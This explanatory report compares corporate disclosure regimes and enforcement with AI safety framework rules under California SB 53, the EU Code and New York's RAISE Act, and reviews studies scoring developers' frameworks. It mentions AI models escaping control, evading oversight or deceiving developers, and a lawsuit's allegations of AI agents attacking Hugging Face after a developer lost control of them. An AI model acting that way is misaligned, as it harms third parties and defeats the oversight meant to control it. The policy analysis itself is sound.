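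XBRL partly solves this problem by letting companies create their own tags when no standard one fits. But other companies don't use those tags, so each one makes filings less comparable. Revising the standard fields also makes it harder to compare one year with the next, though it seems worthwhile when a field has stopped measuring what readers care about. A form for AI safety would probably need revising more often than one for pay, because the tests developers use change so quickly.

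The evidence that templates produce identical prose is weaker. Australia's "race to the middle" and the formulaic language in European sustainability reports are consistent with that claim. But none of these studies compared wording before and after companies had to use a free-text template, and companies copied risk factors from each other without one. A free-text box most likely ensures that a company writes about a subject. Whether the answer contains any facts depends on whether the box requires them, such as the name of the highest-risk supplier and the date of its last inspection.

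| Template | What it made comparable | How companies can satisfy it without informing readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tagged numbers (XBRL) | The same accounting figure across companies and years | Fill blanks with zeros, or create custom tags that no competitor uses |
| Prescribed figures (UK pay gap) | Pay gaps and women's share of each quarter of the pay range | Split the workforce into separate entities, or leave out partners as the rules allow |
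| Closed questions (Canada's questionnaire) | Whether a company says it has a policy or assesses its results | Answer yes because a policy exists on paper |
| Compulsory topics in free text (Australia's statements) | Whether a statement covers each topic | Write a general sentence on each topic and disclose no more than competitors do |

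## How much does enforcement matter?

A template makes empty answers easier to spot, but companies can keep giving them if nobody objects. An enforcer can check four different things. Suppose a chemical company must publish a yearly account of how it prevents leaks. The enforcer can ask:

- whether the account exists
- whether it has the required content, such as the number of leaks at each plant
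- whether that number is true
- whether the company's conduct matched its words, for example whether it replaced its old valves by June as promised

The checks further down the list take more work. An enforcer can find a missing document by going through a list of companies, but has to read the document to find missing content. Checking truth or conduct usually requires evidence from inside the company.

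| Regime | Existence | Content | Truth | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK modern slavery statements | Court action possible but never taken | Topics still optional | No routine check | No duty to act |
| UK pay gap figures | Regulator pursues latecomers | Fixed list of figures | Letters about implausible figures | No duty to narrow the gap |
| SEC risk factors | Missing sections can draw a letter | Comment letters | SEC cases and shareholder suits | No duty to reduce the risk |
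| US mine-safety records | Same as for other SEC filings | Fixed list of facts | Regulator holds the same records | Mine inspectors, under a separate law |

Most disclosure regimes focus on whether a company has produced the required document. Of those in the table, only American securities law has led to large penalties for false statements. Disclosure rules rarely cover conduct. Australia's modern slavery law, for example, set no penalty for companies that broke the commitments in their statements. California's SB 53 is unusual in allowing fines for an AI developer that breaks its own safety framework.

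### Getting companies to publish

The UK's pay gap rules show that a regulator can get employers to comply by identifying those that miss the deadline and writing to them. After the first deadline, in April 2018, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the rules, wrote to the roughly one in eight employers that had missed it and threatened to investigate them. By that August, it reported that every employer it had identified as covered had published its figures. An employer that kept refusing could eventually have faced a court order and an unlimited fine, but the commission apparently never needed either.

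Many more companies failed to publish modern slavery statements than pay figures. Since no one seems to have been fined under either regime, the threat of a fine can't explain much of the difference. It probably mattered more that someone knew which employers were late with their pay figures and contacted them, although pay figures are also easier to produce.

In March 2020 the commission suspended enforcement because of the pandemic, and far fewer employers reported that year. Many were severely disrupted, but the figures described pay in April 2019, so a good number had probably already calculated them and chosen not to publish.

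### Asking for what is missing

SEC comment letters are the best-studied attempt to police the content of corporate disclosures. They carry no fine, but companies often respond by promising to change their next filing. The SEC later publishes the correspondence, so competitors and their lawyers can see what its staff objected to.

Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, tested whether those competitors act on it. They measured how much companies that had received no letter changed their risk factors the following year. The changes were larger if SEC staff had commented on the risk factors of the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry. Since only about 5% of annual filings draw a letter about risk factors, an effect on the companies that receive none could matter more than the effect on those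 that do.

A company can rewrite its risk factors without saying anything new, so Brown and colleagues also measured the text that a company did not share with its industry or the wider market. This company-specific text increased after the industry leader received a letter. The companies that added it were then less likely to receive a letter about their own risk factors.

The study has some limits. The SEC doesn't choose its targets at random, so a shock to an industry, such as a new tariff, could prompt both the letter to the leader and the rewriting by everyone else. Company-specific text can also be trivial. Receiving fewer letters shows that the new text satisfied SEC staff, but not that it was useful to investors.

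The last result is also hard to reconcile with *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, which found that SEC staff send fewer letters to companies whose wording is common in their industry. Both results may be right. In an ordinary year, unusual wording may attract the staff's attention. But once they have questioned the industry leader about a subject such as its dependence on one supplier, they will probably look for the same gap at other companies, and they will have no reason to ask a company that has already named its supplier. If so, being specific helps companies avoid letters mainly on subjects the staff have recently raised.

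Companies that receive SEC comment letters generally do what the SEC asks. *Responses to SEC Comment Letters on Cybersecurity Disclosures* compared the recipients of 52 letters from 2011 to 2019 with similar companies that received none, and found that recipients changed the text the staff had questioned. Their share prices fell around the dates of their replies. Investors may have learned bad news or worried that the extra detail would help attackers. Either way, managers had a reason to avoid volunteering such detail.

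Climate disclosure offers a rough comparison between guidance and letters. The SEC's 2010 guidance mostly produced boilerplate. In 2021 and 2022, SEC staff sent companies letters about climate under essentially the same rules. Cong, Li and colleagues found in *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures* that companies then wrote more about climate risk in their next 10-Ks. The increase was larger for companies more exposed to climate change and for those whose shares had fallen more when the SEC published the letter. But the study identified climate text by counting characteristic word pairs, which companies can add without disclosing any new facts.

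*Relative Risk Revisions and SEC Scrutiny* likewise found more risk factor disclosure in the year after a letter. It also suggests that SEC staff use share prices to direct their attention, looking more closely at a company when investors seem to have revised their view of its risks by more than its disclosures would explain. That would be a sensible way to find missing content, since an omission may be hard to detect from the document alone.

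Reviewers have limited time, so asking about one subject can mean missing problems in another. Mayew (2020) studied letters in which SEC staff asked companies about business with countries the US government considers state sponsors of terrorism. Staff who raised this subject were more likely to have missed an accounting error in the same company's reports. Letters about other risk factors showed no such effect, so policing risk factors doesn't necessarily distract staff from the accounts. The SEC also sent fewer letters in the year to June 2025, after two years of unusually high volumes, according to a survey by the accounting firm EY cited in Mayer Brown's *Fewer Comment Letters, Sharper Focus* (2025).

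### Warning of a risk that has already happened

SEC staff can tell from a filing that a warning is vague, but usually not that it is false. Cases over whether a disclosure is true tend to start when something goes wrong. If a bank's 10-K warns that hackers "may" steal customer records when they already have, readers will reasonably assume that no theft has happened yet.

In 2020, companies began to discover that attackers had compromised Orion, SolarWinds' network-management product, and used it to get into customers' systems. The SEC investigated what some of those customers had told investors, and in October 2024 it settled with four of the companies. The security blogger Dissent (2024) reproduces the SEC's announcement in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. In December the SEC (2024) settled with Flagstar, a bank, over a different attack. All five companies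 settled without admitting or denying the findings. Shareholders had also brought similar claims against Alphabet and Facebook.

| Company | What it told investors | What it knew, or allegedly knew | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million penalty |
| Avaya | The attacker had accessed a "limited number" of emails | The attacker had also accessed at least 145 files | $1 million penalty |
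| Check Point | Generic descriptions of intrusions and their risks | The attacker had entered its systems | $995,000 penalty |
| Mimecast | An account that omitted what kind of code the attacker took and how many encrypted credentials it accessed | The missing details | $990,000 penalty |
| Flagstar | Attacks "may" interrupt its business or compromise customer data | One attack had disrupted its network and exposed the data of about 1.5 million people | $3.55 million penalty |
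| Alphabet | Its risk factors had not materially changed | A bug had exposed private data on its social network, Google+ | Appeals court let the suit proceed in 2021; Alphabet later settled for $350 million |
| Facebook | Misuse of users' data could harm its business | The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data | Appeals court let the suit proceed in 2023 |

The companies' faults differed, though the cases are usually all labelled "hypothetical risk". Unisys, Flagstar and Facebook fit that label well. Avaya's statement about emails was a half-truth, and Mimecast left out facts that would have shown how serious the attack was. The claim against Alphabet was about reusing old disclosures. Its quarterly reports referred investors to the risk factors in its last 10-K, which it had written before it found the bug.

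Check Point is the most interesting case because its fault was vagueness. Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions with Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024) describes the order as going further than earlier cases, because the SEC objected to the disclosure as generic and not tailored to the company, even though the disclosure did not present attacks as purely hypothetical. Check Point paid almost exactly what Avaya paid for understating an attack. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the four settlements. They warned that companies afraid of being second-guessed would fill their risk factors with immaterial incidents.

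The four companies in the October settlements paid penalties totaling just under $7 million, about a fiftieth of Alphabet's settlement with its shareholders. Private suits therefore probably worry a company's lawyers more than such penalties do.

Courts don't all accept the theory behind those suits. In 2015 a different appeals court, ruling on a claim against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoned that risk factors are about the future and aren't meant to tell investors what is already going wrong. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, which might have settled the question, but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it. Bloomberg Government reports that Nasdaq has since asked the SEC to write into its rules that risk factors are only forward-looking. That change could curb suits over risks that have already materialized, but it would also remove one of the few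 legal reasons for a company to disclose that a risk has occurred instead of saying that it may.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds was partly about a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which said that SolarWinds strictly limited its employees' access to its network. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave employees administrative access, which opens the whole network, on a "largely indiscriminate basis" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). In July 2024 the judge let the SEC pursue its fraud claims over the statement. He found it misleading, as alleged, about at least access controls and passwords (Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*).

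He dismissed most of the rest. He found that the company's other public statements before the attack were "puffery", praise too vague for an investor to rely on, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. He also found that the company's first reports of the attack, in December 2020, were not misleading.

The SEC (2025) dropped the case for good on November 20, 2025, before any court had decided whether the surviving allegations were true. It said it did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The SEC obtained penalties from four users of the compromised software but nothing from the company that made it.

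### Assurers, investors and customers

Outside assurance is the closest substitute for a regulator that checks whether disclosures are true. The company hires an accounting firm or similar specialist to compare its statements with the evidence. For "reasonable" assurance, the assurer does enough testing to give an opinion that the information is right. "Limited" assurance involves less testing, and the assurer reports only that it found nothing to suggest the information is wrong.

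Assurance works best where a rule already requires facts, because an assurer can check "we inspected 40 suppliers" against the inspection reports but has nothing to check "we take our suppliers' welfare seriously" against. If the company can choose its own wording, the prospect of an audit may even encourage it to remove claims that an auditor could test. The company also picks and pays the assurer, which gives the assurer a reason to be lenient.

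Investors can react without waiting for a regulator. *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?* (Chen, Henry and Jiang, 2022) compared 279 cases of corporate data breaches with matched companies that had not been breached. Breached companies added more text about cyber risk to their next 10-K, but only if the breach was severe, and they added even more if the press had covered their security problems heavily. Fear of lawsuits did not seem to be the main motive, and the gap between breached and other companies was about the same before and after the SEC issued guidance on cyber disclosure in 2011.

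Share prices fell when a breached company cut its cyber risk text, and did not react significantly when it added some. Investors apparently expect a company to write more after a breach. But Chen and colleagues measured the amount of text using keywords, so a company that replaced three generic paragraphs with one precise one might count as having cut its text. If investors also judge disclosures by the amount of text, their pressure will produce longer risk factors rather than better ones.

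Direct contact looks more promising, judging by the link between investor engagement and specific climate commitments.

Customers may get better answers than investors because they can take their business elsewhere. SolarWinds argued that it had written its Security Statement for customers, not investors. The judge didn't accept that this protected the company from a fraud claim. But writing for customers may help explain why the statement made checkable claims about access and passwords, which buyers of security-sensitive software ask about before they sign.

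This works only if the buyer cares about the answer. The UK government buys from companies whose modern slavery statements fell short of its own guidance, and the studies of those statements don't mention any company losing a contract over it. American import bans on goods made with forced labor, which cut off suppliers' sales, got a much faster response.

### Does punishing falsehood make companies vaguer?

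One objection to punishing false statements is that companies' lawyers will learn to make fewer statements that could be false. Suppose two software companies both give nearly every employee administrative access. One writes on its website that it restricts such access to people who need it, and the other writes that it takes security seriously. Under the SolarWinds ruling, the first company could face a fraud case, while the second company's statement would be puffery. A law that punishes only falsehood therefore gives companies a reason to choose the vaguer statement, even though customers learn less from it.

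Some evidence suggests that companies respond this way. Judges tended to favor less specific warnings. When they accepted warnings, their most common stated reason was that the company had warned investors of risks that could change its results, which even a generic warning can do. Companies also seem to make their environmental disclosures harder to verify after competitors are sued.

Other evidence suggests that enforcement helps. In Nelson and Pritchard's study, the threat of lawsuits seemed to improve voluntary risk factors. The Check Point settlement also shows that an enforcer can treat vagueness as deception, but that case depended on the SEC knowing about a specific intrusion that the vague text concealed. When nothing has gone wrong yet, an enforcer will find it hard to call a generic paragraph about a company's safeguards misleading, because an outsider can't point to anything it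 conceals.

A rule that requires particular content changes the choice. Suppose both software companies had to report what percentage of their employees had administrative access. A company that wrote only "We take security seriously" would then violate the rule, and a reviewer could reject the disclosure without investigating. The company would have to give a number, and a false one would expose it to the same fraud claim as its competitor. Such a rule needs both kinds of enforcement, because if nobody checks the number, a company can invent one, as the sixteen employers that reported pay gaps of exactly zero may have done.

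So enforcement that targets only false statements can reward vagueness, while enforcement that targets missing content makes vagueness riskier. The evidence for the first claim is moderate. The reasoning is straightforward and the court rulings fit it, but the rulings cover a small sample of companies that shareholders had chosen to sue. No study seems to have compared how companies wrote about security before and after the SolarWinds ruling or the 2024 settlements.

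The evidence for the second claim is more consistent but less direct. Several studies find that companies change their disclosures when SEC staff ask them to, and Brown and colleagues find that those companies' competitors change theirs too. But most of these studies measure how much companies wrote or changed, and none involves a penalty for missing content. A better test would follow companies in the same industry after one of them pays a fine for a false statement, and again after one pays a fine for omitting a required fact.

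## What must AI safety frameworks contain under current rules?

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and so decides how much it requires.

### Ten topics and no standards

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to companies that have trained or started to train a "frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large developers have to publish a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

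The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which the law defines narrowly. A risk qualifies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

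A large developer must describe how it approaches ten topics:

- following national and international standards and industry best practice
- defining capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using outside assessors
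- updating the framework, including what triggers an update
- protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure its staff carry all this out
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight

The law doesn't specify a method or threshold for any of these. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer has to discuss thresholds but can set them wherever it likes, and "we use outside experts where appropriate" might be enough to meet the requirement on assessors. In this respect SB 53 is closer to Australia's modern slavery law, which lists topics companies must cover, than to the American mine-safety rule, which lists facts they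 must report.

The Legislature seems to have wanted more uniformity than it got. In SB 53's opening findings, it described some developers' voluntary reporting as inconsistent or insufficient and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law made the reporting mandatory, but it provides no template and doesn't require any figures in the framework.

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This is stronger than the rule for SEC risk factors, which companies can rewrite without giving reasons. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to mark what they changed or keep the old version online. A developer may also weaken a safeguard, as long as it publishes and justifies the change, and the text doesn't settle which version it must follow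 between making the change and publishing it.

Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see where a developer has redacted something, whereas they can't see when a company has left its main supplier out of a 10-K. They still can't tell whether the developer left a detail out of the original text.

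### Releases and incidents

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all of this in the system card, a technical document they often publish with a model anyway.

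The report should be harder to fill with boilerplate than the framework, because it covers one model and its test results. Similarly, in cybersecurity disclosures, reports of particular attacks contained less boilerplate than descriptions of governance. However, the law requires only a summary of the results. "The model did not reach our threshold" might satisfy that requirement without telling a reader whether the model came close.

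A developer doesn't have to publish a report on models it uses only in-house. Instead, it sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, and the office keeps them confidential. This may keep a lot from the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market.

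Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These reports are also exempt from public records requests. The Legislature and the governor may see them, possibly with redactions, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the office will produce a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. Outsiders therefore can't compare an individual incident report with the developer's framework the way investors can compare an 8-K with a 10-K.

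The law defines incidents narrowly. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The complaint summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) alleges that in July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said five customer datasets were accessed. Unless someone was hurt, the attack seems to count as a critical safety incident only if the agents' behavior met the test for deception.

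### The cost of a precise promise

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or submit a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but section 22757.15 sets no penalty for them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

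The fourth violation gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for 30 days before release, while another's promises "appropriate external testing". When a competitor launches a new model, both developers respond by releasing theirs after 20 days of testing. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, so its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording the next year.

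The law's protection for honest mistakes doesn't remove this incentive. It covers a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time, but not a failure to follow the framework. Even if the first developer sincerely expected to test for 30 days, a court could still fine it for stopping at 20, though the penalty could be small. SB 53 has no safe harbor for such promises comparable to the 1995 one for company forecasts.

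Two other provisions discourage vagueness. One requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, so a framework that never mentions them would not comply. The attorney general could argue that "we set appropriate thresholds" doesn't comply either, but it's unclear how much detail a court would demand. The other provision bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and might apply to a framework in which a developer praises its "robust containment" after its agents have repeatedly escaped. But the attorney general would need to point to an incident, as the SEC did in its case against Check Point. Neither provision requires a developer to give a number.

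Developers can also be liable for safety promises under older laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this with 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

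No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged violations, which could far exceed an SB 53 fine. Some of the assurances cited in the complaint are fairly general, so vague wording may not protect a developer once something has gone wrong.

### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" (roughly, large-scale) risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. Providers don't have to sign the Code, but regulators presume that those who follow it comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

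The Code goes further than SB 53 by having signatories define measurable tiers of risk, though they choose the tiers themselves. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what a framework based mainly on the chapter might look like. Its headings include monitoring after release, independent external assessors, the contents of model reports, and "promotion of a healthy risk culture". A developer could easily write boilerplate under the last heading, but this would be harder under the heading on model reports if the developer has to give results.

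The more important difference is that signatories write their frameworks for the European Commission's AI Office, and the Code calls for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An official who reads "appropriate testing" can therefore ask the developer what it means. Developers may also be franker with a regulator than in a document that competitors and potential attackers can read, but outsiders then have less information for comparing developers.

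New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 were meant to address this by aligning the act with SB 53, although SB 53 is not very specific about frameworks either. Large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a framework (Davis Polk), and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

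A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It may be able to require particular facts or a template without another law. SB 53 gives no California agency comparable power over frameworks.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
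| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, which the Commission has enforced since August 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Who must have a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Signatories with the most advanced models | Large frontier developers |
| Required content | Ten topics, with no set methods or thresholds | Risk assessment, measurable risk tiers, safeguards, security and model reports | Close to California's |
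| Format | Free text | Mostly free text | Free text, unless the regulator's rules specify otherwise |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office | The public and the state regulator |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Serious incidents, to regulators | Safety incidents |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Commission can demand information, access to models or recalls | Department of Financial Services makes rules and enforces them; up to $1 million per violation |

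### No federal equivalent

No federal statute appears to require AI developers to publish a safety framework. The federal government has instead "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order didn't repeal SB 53. Congress could override it, though, and members have proposed several bills that would affect state laws or create federal oversight:

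- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).
- In July, Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described H.R. 9925 as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

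None of these seems to have become law by early December.

It is unclear whether any federal contract already requires a safety framework, though one could do so without a new statute. SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A clause that forbade a developer to publish certain safeguards could therefore override part of SB 53. If a contract instead required more detail than SB 53 does, there would usually be no conflict, and the developer would have to comply with both.

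### The argument over flexibility

SB 53's supporters see its lack of technical standards as an advantage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed the bill in September 2025 and preferred disclosure to prescriptive technical mandates. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the fullest recent defense. It argues that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they act too late. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions, and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. Brookings similarly defends disclosure as groundwork for future policy.

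This is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, since within a year or two every new model might pass it, or fail it, but it is a weaker argument against requiring facts. A law could let each developer choose its tests but still require it to name them, give the scores and say who ran them. Ziosi and her co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Some of the people behind the defense also have ties to AI developers, who naturally like rules they can write themselves. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

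Critics object that SB 53 requires developers to state their intentions but doesn't verify that they follow them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. That score depends on the principles chosen. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a more specific complaint, which is easier to check, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

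SB 53 protects whistleblowers and gives the Office of Emergency Services incident reports and risk summaries, but it doesn't authorize the office to inspect a model or audit a framework. Attorney General Bonta can issue subpoenas, but he says in his complaint that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

California has started to build a system of outside checks on AI. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, warning against a separate California regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

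Neither law seems to require frontier developers to undergo a general safety audit, since the state was still recommending one two months later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, proposes mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would have the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards. If the Legislature agrees, developers will lose some of the freedom that SB 53's supporters defend.

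## Are published AI safety frameworks already generic?

SB 53 lets developers decide how much detail to put in their safety frameworks, and reviewers who have scored the frameworks have mostly found too little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks that companies published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These versions were written before SB 53 took effect, so the scores reflect how companies wrote when publication was voluntary.

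The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a subject it left out, 25% if its treatment was sketchy and up to 100% if it was exemplary. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". This is a demanding standard for a young industry, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that 82% of the text is boilerplate. The scores also measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, so a company could score well on thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model.

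It is fairer to compare frameworks with what companies have already written. A framework that combined the twelve frameworks' best treatment of each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies spread generic warnings by copying each other's risk factors, but AI developers could make their frameworks more informative by copying each other's best commitments. Some of those commitments may be easy to make, though, because a company whose models are far from dangerous gives up little by promising strict safeguards. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers.

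The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Five of the nine also appear in the SaferAI study.

| Developer | SaferAI framework score, 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, July 2026 | Index overall grade, winter 2025 to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
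| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ to C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D to D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C to C |
| xAI | 16% | D | D to F |

The other four companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) had published no full framework and got a D- or an F in that category. The changes in overall grades are weak evidence of a trend, since reviewers choose their own weights and the institute has changed the number of indicators over time. The institute concluded that the five companies in the table had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

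*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers developers' disclosures more broadly, found that transparency declined after an initial improvement.

### Clear procedures, vague limits

The frameworks are most specific about procedure. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them, and many promised only to "consider" a pause. Climate reports under New Zealand's mandate were also much stronger on governance than on metrics and targets.

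The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. One reason may be that nobody knows how to estimate the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. A developer can still set a measurable limit on what a model can do. In METR's example framework, a model crosses the limit for cyberattacks if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

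A few companies have published numbers of this kind. The startup Magic tied a threshold to a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. xAI said it would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Neither number is very good. Today's leading models would presumably pass Magic's threshold easily, and xAI's limit would have allowed a model that lied 49% of the time. But readers could see these weaknesses only because the companies had committed to a number. Zhu found that xAI replaced its figure in June 2026 with unspecified "risk acceptance criteria", which are much harder to criticize.

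### Frequent changes, mostly for the worse

AI developers change many of their commitments between framework versions, so stickiness isn't the problem with these documents. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers, commitment by commitment. The earlier versions contained about 540 commitments, and developers materially changed 306 of them, more than half. This measure isn't equivalent to the one used on the 10-K.

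Three-quarters of those changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to mention a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Stelling and colleagues found that the same revision replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". They also note that xAI dropped specific capability thresholds from its draft framework in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

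In the eight revisions that came with a changelog or announcement, developers' summaries fully identified only 36% of the material changes, counting new commitments. They mentioned the general subject of another 34% but not what had changed, and gave no indication of the remaining 30%. They failed to fully identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

These figures depend on many judgment calls. Zhu alone wrote the coding rules and settled disputes, and Claude models did much of the coding, including for Anthropic's policies. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, the main rates moved by only a few points, but no second person has checked the coding. The unit of analysis also matters, since developers failed to fully identify 64% of changed commitments but 49% of changed sections.

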